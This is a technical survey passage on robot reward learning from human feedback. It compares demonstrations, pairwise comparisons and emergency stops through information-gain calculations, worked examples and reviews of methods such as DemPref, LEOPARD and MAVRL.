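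Emergency stops can reveal less than comparisons, even when the absence of a stop counts as feedback. If a person slightly prefers one of two goals in a room, they will let the robot reach either, whereas a comparison or a perfect demonstration would reveal which one they prefer.

### What one environment cannot show

Even unlimited feedback of every type can leave the reward undetermined if it all comes from one environment. Suppose a doormat lies in front of the goal, so every run that reaches the goal also crosses the mat once. The person's reward gives the goal a weight of 2 and the mat a weight of 0, while a second reward swaps these weights. Every run has the same return under both rewards, so every demonstration, comparison and stop has the same probability, whether or not the feedback is noisy. In a house where the mat lies by the window, a robot optimizing the second reward would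 go to the window.

Larian and colleagues prove a general version of this for noise-free feedback. Their theorem compares environments by the differences in feature totals between pairs of possible runs, and all combinations of those differences. In the first house, the goal and the mat always change together, so every difference lies along the direction (1, 1). The second house adds directions that the first lacks. Whenever a second environment does this, some wrong reward fits all possible feedback from the first environment but conflicts with feedback from the second.

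The proof constructs the wrong reward using a direction u that is at right angles to all the differences in the first environment but not to all those in the second. In the example, u is (−1, 1). Adding any multiple of u to the true weights changes no comparison in the first house, because u contributes nothing to any difference there, but a large enough multiple reverses some comparison in the second. Adding 2u to (2, 0) gives (0, 2), the rival reward that ranks the mat higher. The reversed comparison may involve two runs that the robot would never choose, so the theorem guarantees an error in the reward but not in behaviour.

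Environments can also differ in what demonstrations reveal, even when all the features vary freely in each. The robot can reach the goal or cross the rug separately in both the open room and the blocked room, yet perfect demonstrations in the open room don't determine what it should do in the blocked one. In the blocked room the person would demonstrate staying put, which shows that g + r ≤ 0. Combined with demonstrations of A, this reduces the share of directions still possible from 1/4 to 1/8 without any comparisons.

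To test how much the layout matters, Larian and colleagues sampled 200 grids of six squares, each with two kinds of square and a randomly placed end point. For each grid, they computed the region of rewards consistent with all the optimal demonstrations. Some layouts narrowed this region to a thin wedge, while others left it much larger, typically when one kind of square was more common and the best runs were harder to tell apart by their features. More demonstrations would not have shrunk these larger regions, but rearranging the squares could.

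## Choosing which type of feedback to ask for on a limited budget

Most people will give a robot only a few minutes of feedback, such as answers to ten questions or one or two demonstrations of a task. That time should go to the type of feedback that teaches the robot the most in a short session, which may not be the type that works best in the long run.

### Expected information gain

Jeon and colleagues propose that the robot should ask for whichever type of feedback has the highest expected information gain, which is how much an answer should reduce the robot's uncertainty, averaged over the answers the person might give. Uncertainty, or entropy, is measured in bits, and a fair coin flip has one bit. For a list of probabilities p, the entropy is H = −Σ p · log₂ p. The robot near the rug starts with three equally likely candidate reward functions, so its uncertainty is log₂ 3, or about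 1.585 bits.

The expected gain from a question is

H(answer) − Σ P(w) · H(answer | w),

where the sum runs over the candidate weightings w. The first term is the robot's uncertainty about what the person will answer. The second is the uncertainty that would remain if the robot already knew the reward, because people make mistakes and are sometimes indifferent.

Suppose the person never errs and picks at random between equally good options. If the robot asks for a comparison between B (across the rug to the goal) and C (staying put), a person with H2 picks B, and a person with H1 or H3 picks C. The robot therefore expects B with probability 1/3, so the answer has an entropy of 0.918 bits. Each hypothesis fully determines the answer, so the expected information gain is also 0.918 bits. If the robot instead asks about A and B, it expects A with probability 5/6, and the entropy is 0.650 bits.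 But under H2 the answer is a coin flip, which adds an average of 1/3 bit of randomness. Subtracting that leaves a gain of 0.317 bits.

| What the robot asks for | Gain without noise (bits) | Gain at β = 1 (bits) |
|---|---|---|
| A demonstration | 0.585 | 0.31 |
| A comparison of B and C | 0.918 | 0.42 |
| A comparison of two random trajectories | 0.364 | 0.18 |
| A chance to stop route B | 0.918 | 0.42 |
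| A chance to stop route A | 0.317 | 0.12 |
| A chance to stop route D | 0.317 | 0.20 |

The figures for stops use the stop-or-continue model and count not stopping the robot as an answer. A halted run counts as C, so each chance to stop the robot is a comparison between C and whatever the robot is doing. A chance to stop route B is therefore worth exactly as much as a comparison of B and C. If the robot plans to stay put, both options are C, so the person's reaction is worth nothing.

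The last two rows depend heavily on what we assume indifferent people do. If they never stop the robot, a chance to stop D gives 0.918 bits without noise, and a chance to stop A gives none.

An expected gain is also an average, so the actual gain can be much smaller. In the example H1 is true, so without noise the person will demonstrate A. The robot's uncertainty then falls from 1.585 bits to 1.5, a gain of less than 0.1. Most of the expected 0.585 comes from the one-in-three chance that the person would demonstrate B or C, either of which would identify the reward.

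### Questions that people can answer

The second term in the formula steers the robot away from questions that are hard for the person. An older criterion, volume removal, omits this term and favours pairs for which the robot considers both answers equally likely. Bıyık, Losey and colleagues (2021), in *Learning reward functions from diverse sources of human feedback*, prove that showing the same trajectory twice is an ideal question by this criterion. Expected information gain gives such a question zero, the lowest possible score, because the robot's one bit of uncertainty about the answer is cancelled by one bit for the person's own uncertainty in choosing between identical options.

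Questions about nearly equal options are almost as bad. In one example, a self-driving car is learning a passenger's preferred merging speed, which is between 20 and 30 mph. It might try to halve that range by asking whether the passenger prefers 24.9 or 25.1 mph.

Bıyık and colleagues compared the two criteria with 15 people on two simulated tasks and 12 people on a real robot arm. Each person answered 15 questions of each kind per task, in random order and without knowing which method had produced them. People rated the questions chosen by information gain as easier on all three tasks (p < 0.005). On the simulated tasks, they also preferred the behaviour that the robot learned from those questions. Ease also matters because, according to *Asking Easy Questions* (2019), earlier studies had found that difficult questions can frustrate people.

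### Demonstrations first, comparisons later

Jeon and colleagues tested the choice between demonstrations and comparisons on simulated grids of 25 by 25 squares. The reward depended on how red, green and blue each square was, and the simulated person made no mistakes. The robot could ask for feedback ten times in four grids, and its regret was measured in four others and averaged over 50 true rewards. Demonstrations narrowed the possible rewards quickly and then levelled off, while comparisons were slower but eventually narrowed them further. A robot that could choose between the two asked for demonstrations early and comparisons later, which gave it the advantages of both.

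The method may have slightly favoured demonstrations in the early choices. At each step the robot chose the type of feedback that would leave fewer possible rewards, but it judged a comparison by its less helpful answer and a demonstration by its average result.

Despite this finding, the best first question in the rug example is a comparison, because A is best, or tied for best, under all three candidates, so the robot starts out knowing most of what a demonstration could teach it. If the robot instead knew nothing about the weights g (goal) and r (rug), and every direction of (g, r) were equally likely, each of the four trajectories would be best for a quarter of the directions.

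| What the robot asks for, without noise | Gain at the start (bits) | Gain after a demonstration of A (bits) |
|---|---|---|
| A demonstration | 2 | 0 |
| A comparison of B and C | 1 | 1 |
| Any other comparison | 1 | 0 |
| A chance to stop route B | 1 | 1 |
| A chance to stop route A or D | 1 | 0 |

This is the same pattern on a smaller scale. The first demonstration shows the sign of both weights. No single comparison can do this, because an answer with two options carries at most one bit. A second demonstration only repeats the first, but comparing B and C adds a full bit.

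*INQUIRE* (Fitzgerald, Koppol and colleagues, 2023) extended the choice to four types of feedback: demonstrations, corrections, comparisons and yes-or-no ratings. *Exploring Diverse Interaction Types for Human-in-the-Loop Robot Learning* (Callaghan, 2023) describes tests of this method with a perfect simulated teacher. In all three tasks that allowed demonstrations, the robot asked for one demonstration and then switched to comparisons, though in Lunar Lander it occasionally asked for another demonstration. Repeated demonstrations were least useful when the robot always began in the same state, because a perfect teacher would show almost the same thing each time.

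However, choosing the best next request each time does not guarantee the best series of requests. Callaghan also taught simulated robots to arrange pizza toppings. When the robot's form of reward function matched the teacher's, twenty demonstrations did at least as well as twenty requests that the robot chose by information gain. In one case the demonstrations did clearly better, with a final score of 0.998 compared with 0.926.

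### Does the order matter?

Bıyık and colleagues prove that a robot with a fixed set of demonstrations and a fixed number of questions can expect to gain at least as much information if the demonstrations come first as if they come last. This is because a demonstration is equally informative whenever the person gives it, but the robot can choose better questions after seeing the demonstrations.

The theorem rests on several assumptions:

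- The robot has no influence on the demonstrations. If it could choose where they start, or ask the person to concentrate on one feature, earlier answers might help it to get better demonstrations.
- People follow the Boltzmann model, and each piece of feedback depends only on the reward and not on earlier feedback.
- The robot chooses its questions by expected information gain.

The proof holds for a single question. For several, it also requires that choosing the best next question at each step produces the best series, and the paper acknowledges that information gain doesn't guarantee this. The theorem also compares only the order in which feedback is collected, so it gives no reason to prefer five demonstrations to one.

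In the rug example with the original three candidates and no noise, the order makes no difference. The best question is B against C whether or not the robot has seen a demonstration, and the two pieces of feedback together have an expected gain of 1.13 bits in either order. The order also made little difference when Bıyık and colleagues tested the theorem on four simulated tasks with one demonstration and 15 comparisons. Starting with the demonstration was consistently better, but leaving it out did far more harm than using it late.

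In a separate simulation, the robot learned the weights as accurately from one demonstration and ten comparisons as from 20 to 35 comparisons alone, depending on the task. The robot chose these comparisons by volume removal, so a demonstration might replace fewer comparisons if they were chosen better. Three demonstrations were better than one in Lunar Lander, but worse on a simulated robot arm, where good demonstrations are harder to produce.

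### When the person is noisy

Ghosal and colleagues calculated the expected gain from the best available demonstration, comparison and stop at different values of β, using the same value for all three types. Demonstrations were the most informative when the person was reliable, but comparisons were the most informative when the person was very noisy. The robot should therefore start with comparisons if the person is very noisy. This is surprising because a demonstration is a choice among many more options than a comparison.

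The problem is the number of options. Suppose a robot must learn which of four doors a person wants it to use. Reaching the right door has a reward of 5, and every other outcome has a reward of 0. Of the 100 possible trajectories, one leads to each door and the other 96 reach none. The robot can ask for a demonstration or for a comparison of two doors.

| Noise | Gain from a demonstration (bits) | Gain from a comparison of two doors (bits) |
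|---|---|---|
| None | 2.00 | 0.50 |
| β = 1 | 1.12 | 0.47 |
| β = 0.5 | 0.13 | 0.31 |

At β = 0.5, about 86% of demonstrations wander and reveal nothing about the doors, because there are 96 wandering paths, even though none is attractive on its own. A comparison avoids this by making the person choose between two informative options. But if the person wants neither of the doors shown, they pick one at random. Ghosal and colleagues find the same trade-off in a similar toy problem. Comparisons do better when there are many uninformative options and few things the person might care about, while demonstrations do better when the robot doesn't know which of many things to ask about.

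The robot therefore needs a good estimate of β both to choose which type of feedback to ask for and to interpret the answer. If the true value in the example is 0.5 and the robot assumes 1, it expects a demonstration to be worth more than twice as much as a comparison, when it is actually worth less than half as much. In one of Ghosal and colleagues' simulations, comparisons were much more reliable than demonstrations (β = 10 against 0.1), and using the right values to choose the type of feedback made a large difference. In another, demonstrations were the most reliable type and the robot overestimated β for every type. It still mostly asked for demonstrations, so most of the harm came from treating them as more reliable than they were.

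### Chosen pairs and random pairs

Larian and colleagues compared the types of feedback in a grid with two features. At every budget they tried, from 1 to 20 pieces of feedback, demonstrations left the smallest region of possible rewards, followed by comparisons, corrections and stops. A single demonstration reduced the region to a narrow wedge, and further ones changed it little. Comparisons came close to demonstrations only after about 15 answers. The paper describes them as overtaking demonstrations, but its measurements don't show this. Stops levelled off with a much larger region.

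The experiment favoured demonstrations because the simulated person never made a mistake and the researchers chose the pairs to compare at random. In the rug example with three candidates, a random comparison is less useful than a demonstration, but the best comparison is more useful. A fair test of comparisons on a small budget would let the robot choose the pairs.

Stops can also seem better than comparisons when the pairs are chosen at random. In a second world, where a robot has to reach a goal without touching lava, Larian and colleagues found that random stops led to lower regret than random comparisons. The stops tended to come just before the robot entered the lava, which was by far the most important feature of the reward, while two random trajectories rarely differed in whether they touched it. Similarly, near the rug, a chance to stop route B is worth two and a half times as much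 as a random comparison. But the robot could get the same information by asking the person to compare B with C, without setting off towards the rug.

The studies used different conditions, which explains most of the disagreement:

| Study | Did the person err? | How were the comparisons chosen? | Finding |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jeon and colleagues | No | By the robot | Demonstrations best early, comparisons later |
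| Bıyık and colleagues, simulations | In comparisons | By the robot | One demonstration saves 10 to 25 comparisons |
| Ghosal and colleagues | Yes, equally in all types | By the robot | Comparisons best if the person is very noisy |
| Larian and colleagues | No | At random | Demonstrations best for budgets up to 20 |

When a robot has little information about the reward function, it should start by asking for a demonstration if the person can give a good one. The advantage of a demonstration is largest when the alternative is a badly chosen comparison, and it shrinks as the robot learns more or the person's feedback becomes noisier.

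### Choosing the room as well as the question

More feedback from one environment can't reveal what that environment hides, so a small budget may have to cover several. Larian and colleagues propose a method called HSCOT that first chooses the environments and then the feedback. It works in two stages:

1. List every distinct inequality on the weights that feedback in any of the training environments could produce. Choose the environment that offers the most, then the one that adds the most new ones, and continue until the chosen environments cover the whole list.
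2. Within those environments, choose the piece of feedback that gives the most inequalities not yet covered, and repeat until nothing is missing.

Near the rug, the true reward implies four distinct inequalities: g ≥ 0, r ≤ 0, g − r ≥ 0 and g + r ≤ 0. Feedback in the open room can provide all four, while feedback in the room where a sofa blocks the way round can provide only the first, second and fourth. The method therefore chooses only the open room. A demonstration of A gives the first three inequalities, so the method requests it first. Either a comparison of B and C or an emergency stop on route B then gives the fourth.

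The researchers tested this on 50 grids and 50 lava worlds, holding back ten of each to measure regret. In the grids, the greedy method had no regret in the held-out environments with any type of feedback. The same amount of randomly chosen feedback left substantial regret every time. In the lava worlds, regret under the greedy method was close to zero. The weakest type was again the stop, which left an average regret of 0.188 in a map of all 50 lava worlds, compared with zero for the other types. (The true reward subtracts 8 for a step on lava.)

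Learning from emergency stops also took the most lava worlds, because each stop gives information only about the path the robot was on. The table gives the average number of environments used.

| Feedback | Grids, greedy | Grids, random | Lava worlds, greedy | Lava worlds, random |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Demonstrations | 4.3 | 5.2 | 5.5 | 7.1 |
| Comparisons | 6.3 | 7.2 | 7.5 | 7.9 |
| Stops | 5.8 | 6.9 | 12.0 | 15.0 |

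A robot couldn't use this teaching method as it stands. The simulated teacher knows the true reward, so it can work out in advance which inequality each piece of feedback will give. A robot that is still learning the reward doesn't know how the person will answer, so it has to average over the possible answers, as expected information gain does. The results show how much a robot can learn from a few well-chosen pieces of error-free feedback. But the tests compared the method only with random selection, so they don't show how close a robot choosing its own questions would come to those results.

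### What an answer costs

So far a demonstration and a comparison have each counted as one piece of feedback, although one can take much longer than the other. Ghosal and colleagues list this as a limitation of their work. There are two common ways to account for the person's time. Bıyık and colleagues subtract a penalty for this time from the expected information gain, which requires deciding how many bits a minute is worth. Fitzgerald and colleagues divide the gain by the logarithm of the time.

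In the tests that Callaghan describes, a demonstration cost 20, a correction 15, a comparison 10 and a yes-or-no rating 5. Taking logarithms made a demonstration only 1.3 times as expensive as a comparison, rather than twice as expensive. Multiplying all the costs by ten would have reduced this to 1.15, even though their proportions would have stayed the same. Taking costs into account led the robot to ask for more yes-or-no ratings. But the researchers had made up the costs as an illustration, so the experiment can't show which type of feedback is the best value for real people.

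Few studies have measured how much time and effort each type of feedback takes. Koppol, Admoni and Simmons (2021) found in *Interaction Considerations in Learning from Humans* that mental effort and perceived ease of use differ significantly between types of interaction. The figures for time come from studies that were measuring something else. Christiano and colleagues' participants took three to five seconds to compare two short clips. In Ghosal and colleagues' grid game, a demonstration lasted at most 25 steps, or about four seconds, not counting the time people spent studying the reward beforehand. Demonstrating a task on a robot arm probably takes much longer.

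The time the robot spends computing can matter more than the time the person spends giving feedback. On Bıyık and colleagues' real arm, each comparison took about 45 seconds to generate. Suppose that a demonstration gives two bits of information and a comparison gives one, as at the start of the rug example with unknown weights. If a comparison takes four seconds in all, a demonstration gives more information per second only if it takes less than eight seconds. If the person also has to wait 45 seconds for each comparison, a demonstration can take up to about a minute and a half and still give more information per second.

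The same study shows that people judge a method by more than the effort it takes. Fifteen people trained the arm twice, once with five demonstrations and once with one demonstration and 15 comparisons. Many struggled to steer the arm. Participants rated the robot trained with the mixture as better at the task and said they would rather use that method again (p < 0.05 for both), even though they didn't find it significantly easier. Several complained about the wait, which added up to about 11 minutes. The two methods didn't get equal time, so the study can't show which works better in the same amount of time.

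### The price of a stop

Pressing the stop button takes almost no effort, but the robot must already be moving and a person must be watching. Suppose the robot sets off on route B to find out whether the person minds. With the true reward and β = 1, the person stops it 73% of the time, for a return of 0, and otherwise lets it cross the rug, for a return of −1. Route A would have earned 2, so on average the robot gives up about 2.3 units of return for an answer that a comparison on a screen could have provided in a few seconds. With a hot stove in place of the rug, the loss could be much larger.

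Emergency stops require the person's attention. Without noise, a chance to stop route B is worth 0.918 bits if the person is certainly watching, but only 0.25 if there is an even chance that they aren't. The gain falls by almost three quarters because silence could then mean either that the person saw no reason to stop the robot or that they weren't watching. Time spent watching also counts against the budget. Someone who watches for ten minutes in case the robot does something wrong has used ten minutes, even if they never press the button.

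Provoking a stop just to learn from it therefore rarely makes sense. A robot that can simulate its plan can show the simulation to the person and ask whether they would stop the robot, which gives the same information without the danger. If the robot has to work under supervision anyway, collecting this feedback requires no extra supervision, and the robot should learn from both the stops and the runs that the person lets finish.

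| Situation | What to ask for |
|---|---|
| The robot knows little, and the person can do the task well | One demonstration, then comparisons |
| The person can't control the robot well | Comparisons from the start |
| The robot knows what matters to the person, but not how much | Comparisons chosen by expected information gain |
| The robot can't choose good pairs to compare | Demonstrations from several starting points |
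| The robot is already working under supervision | Nothing extra: record stops, silence and whether anyone was watching |
| More feedback in this room would only repeat what the robot knows | The same types of feedback in a different room |

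## Combining the three types in one estimate

A robot that has seen a demonstration, a comparison and a stop can learn from all three at once by multiplying their likelihoods. Jeon and colleagues write the probability of n pieces of feedback as

P(c₁, …, cₙ | w) = Π exp(βᵢ · G(cᵢ)) / Σ exp(βᵢ · G(c′)),

where the product runs over the pieces of feedback, and the sum runs over every option c′ in the choice set for piece i. Each piece keeps its own choice set, grounding and β, so a clumsy demonstration counts for less than a careful comparison without anybody setting weights by hand. The factors don't all have to be Boltzmann choices. Any observation model that gives the feedback a probability will do, including the hazard model for stops.

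### The rug example with all three types

Suppose the person demonstrates route A, picks A over B, and later stops the robot on route B before it reaches the rug. With β = 1 for all three types of feedback and the stop-or-continue model for the stop, the likelihoods combine as follows.

| Candidate (goal, rug) | Demonstration of A | "A over B" | Stop of B | Product | Posterior |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
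| H1 (2, −3), true | 0.839 | 0.953 | 0.731 | 0.584 | 0.56 |
| H2 (2, 0) | 0.440 | 0.5 | 0.119 | 0.026 | 0.03 |
| H3 (0, −3) | 0.476 | 0.953 | 0.953 | 0.432 | 0.41 |

The robot is now nearly sure that the person minds the rug. But H1 already had a probability of 0.48 after the demonstration, so the comparison and the stop have added little to it. The comparison doesn't distinguish H1 from H3, and the stop slightly favours H3.

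To separate H1 from H3, the robot needs feedback on runs that differ in whether they reach the goal.

| Next piece of feedback | New probability of H1 | New probability of H3 |
|---|---|---|
| "A over C" | 0.68 | 0.29 |
| Route A finishes without a stop | 0.68 | 0.29 |
| Another demonstration of A | 0.69 | 0.29 |
| Another "A over B" | 0.57 | 0.42 |
| Another stop of B | 0.51 | 0.49 |
| Route B finishes without a stop | 0.78 | 0.10 |

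Five answers of "A over C" in a row would raise the probability of H1 to 0.92. The observation in the last row of the table has the largest effect, but a person with the true reward lets the robot cross the rug only 27% of the time.

The result also depends on the noise settings. If β is 0.3 for the demonstration and 3 for the comparison, the posteriors become 0.48, 0.03 and 0.49. The demonstration was the only evidence that the person wants the goal reached, and a more reliable answer about the rug can't replace it.

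### When one mistake shapes all the feedback

Multiplying the likelihoods is correct only if the pieces of feedback are independent given the reward, meaning that if the robot knew the reward, one piece of feedback would not help it predict the next. People can easily violate this assumption. For example, someone who has just demonstrated route A may pick A over B to be consistent, and the robot will then count one judgment twice.

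A mistaken belief can distort the estimate more. Suppose H2 is true, so the person doesn't mind the robot crossing the rug, but they wrongly believe that its wheels are muddy. They will demonstrate A, pick A over B and stop the robot on B, just as a person with H1 would. After ten rounds of the same three pieces of feedback, the product rule gives H2 a probability of less than one in a trillion. If the robot instead allows a 10% chance that a person with H2 holds this belief throughout, the probability of H2 stays at about 9%. More feedback of the same kind can barely lower it, because a person with H2 and this belief would give the same feedback as a person with H1.

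Using several types of feedback helps when their errors are separate, but it doesn't solve the problem when the same belief affects them all. *Unified Learning from Demonstrations, Corrections, and Preferences during Physical Human-Robot Interaction* (Mehta and Losey, 2022) gives the example of a person who can't reach the far side of a table. All their demonstrations stop short, but they can still compare two runs that reach the far side.

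The types can also disagree systematically. Bıyık and colleagues cite earlier work suggesting that people want an autonomous car to drive more timidly than they do. A robot that multiplies the likelihoods treats this difference as noise, and may settle on a style between how the person drives and how they want the car to drive.

### The choice of feedback type is evidence

Independence is a reasonable assumption when the robot decides which type of feedback to ask for, because the person then considers only one type at a time. When the person can choose, their choice also depends on the reward. Jeon and colleagues model this meta-choice as a Boltzmann choice that comes before the feedback itself:

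P(type i | w) = exp(β₀ · Ḡᵢ) / Σ exp(β₀ · Ḡⱼ),

where the sum runs over the available types j. Ḡᵢ is the average return the person can expect from using type i, allowing for their mistakes, and β₀ measures how carefully they choose between types. The robot multiplies this probability by the usual likelihood of the feedback.

Near the rug, suppose the robot announces that it will take route B. The person can demonstrate a route instead, or let the robot go while keeping a hand on the stop button. With β₀ and every other β set to 1:

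| Candidate | Average return from demonstrating | Average return from relying on the button | Probability of relying on the button |
|---|---|---|---|
| H1 | 1.62 | −0.27 | 0.13 |
| H2 | 1.76 | 1.76 | 0.50 |
| H3 | −0.14 | −0.14 | 0.50 |

A person with H1 has a good reason to demonstrate, since the button can prevent harm but can't get the robot to the goal by a better route. If they rely on the button and press it, the posteriors for the three pieces of feedback change from 0.56, 0.03 and 0.41 to 0.25, 0.04 and 0.71. If they instead choose to demonstrate A as their first feedback, the probability of H1 rises to 0.61, compared with 0.48 when the robot asks for the same demonstration.

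Jeon and colleagues tested this in a simulated grid with lava and a goal, where the person could either correct the robot or switch it off. In one layout every correction went through lava, so switching the robot off was the best choice. A robot that modelled the meta-choice, meaning the person's choice between correcting it and switching it off, became more confident that lava was bad. In another layout a correction was better, and the person's decision not to switch the robot off showed that the goal mattered. Modelling the meta-choice reduced regret in new grids, especially when the simulated person chose carefully between the types.

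A robot that assumed a deliberate choice of feedback type had much higher regret when the simulated person chose the type at random (β₀ = 0). When the person did choose deliberately, the robot's beliefs were much less sensitive to the exact value of β₀. People may also press a button just because it is easier. If demonstrating takes effort worth 2 units of return, the posteriors in the rug example become 0.43, 0.03 and 0.53, so much of the apparent evidence against the goal disappears. I would therefore include the meta-choice only when there is evidence that people choose deliberately, which is unlikely in an emergency.

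### Demonstrations first, comparisons after

Early systems used demonstrations and comparisons in sequence. In 2018, Ibarz and colleagues combined the two to train agents on Atari games. In the version that Mehta and Losey describe and test, the machine first learns a policy by imitating the demonstrations. The person then compares runs of that policy, and the machine learns a reward from those comparisons. The demonstrations influence which runs the person sees, but they don't enter the likelihood of the reward.

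DemPref, the method of Bıyık and colleagues, uses the demonstrations to form an initial belief about the reward weights, then updates that belief by Bayes' rule after each comparison. If the likelihoods are right, this gives the same posterior as multiplying the prior by all the likelihoods at the end.

However, DemPref simplifies the likelihood of a demonstration. Its initial belief is proportional to

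P(w) · exp(β · w · ΣΦ),

where ΣΦ holds the feature totals of all the demonstrations. This leaves out the normalising sum over other trajectories, although DemPref does keep the weights from growing without limit by restricting the length of w to at most 1. In the rug example, a demonstration of A would then be evidence about the goal but not about the rug, because A never touches the rug. A demonstration of staying put would have no effect at all, since its feature totals are zero. With the full likelihood, it would raise H3 from one third to 0.73.

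Comparisons can correct a poor initial belief, but only if the robot has the features that the reward depends on. Mehta and Losey tested DemPref with 500 simulated people, who each gave one demonstration and ten noisy comparisons. The true reward depended on three features of a robot arm's path. With all three, DemPref learned well and did better than their own method. When one was missing, its regret increased as it received more comparisons, because it treated answers about the missing feature as answers about the other two.

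Training on one type of data after another can also lose information. Brown, Ek and Mullins (2025), in *Learning from Preferences and Mixed Demonstrations in General Settings*, warn that a reward network may lose what it learned from demonstrations once training moves to comparisons. On four simulated tasks, they trained one network on demonstrations alone and another on half as many demonstrations followed by comparisons. Even with the best training length for each, the second did worse on every task. In Ant, where a four-legged robot learns to walk, the first network's score was 1,780 and the second's was −766. The smaller number of demonstrations may explain part of the gap.

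### Turning everything into rankings

Another approach is to convert every type of feedback into statements that one trajectory is better than another. A single reward network can then learn from all of them with the kind of loss used for comparisons.

Mehta and Losey generate the missing alternatives by adding smooth random deviations to what the person did. The network learns to score a demonstration above its deviations, and a correction above both its own deviations and the part of the robot's path that the person replaced. The method doesn't need a list of features, but it ranks a demonstration only against similar paths, so the network gets no direct evidence that the demonstration is also better than a very different path.

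The designer implicitly weights each type by hand when choosing how many alternatives to generate. If one demonstration of A produced ten statements of "A over B", the robot would become as sure about the rug as if the person had chosen A over B ten times.

In one study, 15 people taught a real robot arm one of three tasks with four methods, giving six pieces of feedback per method. Mehta and Losey's method received two demonstrations, two corrections and two rankings. It led to lower regret than the method based on Ibarz and colleagues' work on all three tasks (p < 0.05), and participants thought it had learned better. But they didn't find it significantly easier to teach, or report liking the variety of feedback more. The study compares complete algorithms, so it can't show how much of the advantage came from mixing feedback types. Ibarz and colleagues' original method, developed for Atari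 games, was also designed for much more feedback.

Brown and colleagues' method, LEOPARD, ranks demonstrations above everything the robot itself has done. It can also use demonstrations of bad behaviour, which it ranks below the robot's runs. For each trajectory τ that ranks above at least one other, the likelihood has a factor

exp(β · G(τ)) / (exp(β · G(τ)) + Σ exp(β · G(τ′))),

where the sum runs over the trajectories τ′ ranked below it. This replaces the impossible sum over all trajectories with a sum over trajectories that the robot has on record. If the robot near the rug has tried only B and D, a demonstration of A gives posteriors of 0.41, 0.20 and 0.39. H1 and H3 are almost tied because the robot has never tried standing still. The ranking also becomes false if the robot ever does better than the demonstrator.

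LEOPARD outperformed training on demonstrations first and then on comparisons in all four tasks. In Half Cheetah, a simulated running task, it scored 5,650 and the other method scored 1,540. LEOPARD scored 5,020 with demonstrations alone, so most of this gap doesn't come from combining the types. It also used a ranking of the demonstrations, which the other method couldn't use. Brown and colleagues suggest treating a stop as a ranking of the halted run above the planned one, but they haven't tested this.

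### Averaging separately trained reward models

A team that already has a reward model for each type of feedback can average the models' outputs. Baur and colleagues cite a 2025 study by Metz and colleagues, *Reward learning from multiple feedback types*, as a large-scale example of this kind of approach, but object that it needs a rule of thumb to reconcile models that differ in scale and certainty.

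Differences in scale do harm because each model has learned only part of the reward. Scale wouldn't matter if every model had learned all of it, since the average of a reward and twice that reward leads to the same behaviour. Suppose one model learns the weights (0, −3) from comparisons of A and B, and another learns (2, 0) from comparisons of A and C. Their average is (1, −1.5), which has the right proportions. But if the second model learns on twice the scale, its weights are (4, 0) and the average is (2, −1.5). When the sofa blocks the way round, the robot will now cross the rug, because the estimated reward for reaching the goal exceeds the penalty for crossing the rug.

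Averaging also lets a model that has learned nothing about a feature affect that feature's weight as much as a model with strong evidence does. A joint posterior avoids this because feedback that is irrelevant to a weight doesn't change the estimate of that weight.

### One posterior with a likelihood for each type

MAVRL, Baur and colleagues' method, approximates the joint posterior with neural networks. One network takes a state and an action and produces a mean and a variance for the reward, so it represents both the estimate and its uncertainty. A second network estimates Q, which the likelihoods of demonstrations and stops require. Each training step has four parts:

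1. Take a batch of feedback of each type.
2. Draw a random reward for each step from the first network's mean and variance.
3. Calculate how probable each piece of feedback is under that reward, using the observation model for its type.
4. Adjust both networks to make the feedback more probable, with one penalty for straying from the prior and another if the rewards and the Q values contradict each other.

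Adding a new type of feedback requires only a new likelihood. Baur and colleagues say that this removes the need to decide how much each type should count. However, the noise settings and the training objective still affect how much each type counts. As printed, the objective averages the log-likelihoods within each type and then adds the averages. One demonstration would therefore have as much weight as 64 comparisons combined, whereas the product rule counts each piece of feedback once.

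The approaches differ in how they interpret a demonstration and in what determines the influence of each type.

| Approach | What a demonstration is compared with | What sets each type's influence |
|---|---|---|
| DemPref | Nothing explicit | The β for each type |
| Mehta and Losey | Small deviations from it | The number of deviations generated |
| LEOPARD | The robot's own runs | The number of rankings and their β |
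| Averaging | Depends on the separate model | The scale of each model |
| MAVRL | Other actions in the same states | The noise settings and the averaging within types |

Baur and colleagues tested MAVRL on three small grids and three simulated control tasks. Besides the three types in the rug example, they used ratings, which are scores from 1 to 5 for a stretch of behaviour.

| Task | Demonstrations | Comparisons | Ratings | Stops |
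|---|---|---|---|---|
| Each grid | 1 | 64 | 64 | 256 |
| Acrobot and CartPole | 4 | 256 | 256 | 64 |
| Lunar Lander | 32 | 256 | 256 | 256 |

With all four types, MAVRL had the best or nearly the best score on four of the six tasks. It also did better than averaging separately trained models. On their scale from 0 (a random policy) to about 100 (a policy trained on the true reward), the results were:

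| Task | Averaging | MAVRL with all four types |
|---|---|---|
| Grid with a sparse reward | 94 | 100 |
| Grid with a cliff | 55 | 100 |
| Grid with a trap | 47 | 95 |
| Lunar Lander | 60 | 94 |

In the cliff grid, demonstrations alone had scored 80, so averaging in the other types made the result worse.

### Changed surroundings and wrong noise settings

A learned reward should still be useful when the environment changes. To test this, Baur and colleagues kept each learned reward fixed, changed how the environment worked and trained a new policy. In the grids, they made some of the robot's actions random. In Acrobot, where an agent swings up a two-part pendulum, they changed the relative lengths of the parts. In both, the reward learned from all four types generally held up better than either rewards learned from one type or a policy that copied the demonstrations. In Lunar Lander, they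 added wind and stronger gravity. The policy that copied the demonstrations did very badly, while the rewards learned from demonstrations alone and from all four types held up much better.

They also made the feedback much noisier than MAVRL assumed, or changed how readily the person stopped the robot. For example, they generated demonstrations with β = 0.1 while MAVRL still assumed β = 10. When they corrupted just one of the comparisons, ratings or stops, MAVRL with all four feedback types kept at least 90% of its original score in every grid.

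Corrupted demonstrations did far more damage. MAVRL kept only 38% of its score in the cliff grid and 50% in the sparse-reward grid, though it kept 77% in the trap grid. Corrupting all four types did about as much damage in the first two grids, where MAVRL kept 43% and 50% of its score. The other types still helped somewhat when only the demonstrations were corrupted, because a robot that learned from corrupted demonstrations alone did even worse in those two grids. All these figures are rough because each condition had only ten runs.

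This is again partly because the robot had only one demonstration in each grid. Averaging within types may make the problem worse by giving that demonstration so much weight.

MAVRL simulated all of its feedback, generating each piece from the true reward independently of the others. Its corruption tests changed the amount of noise but didn't introduce a false belief that affected every type of feedback. Therefore, its finding that good feedback can make up for bad may not hold for a person who is consistently mistaken.

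### When another type does not help

In practice, extra feedback sometimes makes the robot's decisions worse, although it can't do so on average if the observation models are right and the calculation is exact. In Lunar Lander, MAVRL scored 116 with demonstrations alone, but 94 with the same number of demonstrations plus 768 pieces of feedback of the other three types. The drop was probably caused by errors in the approximation or in training.

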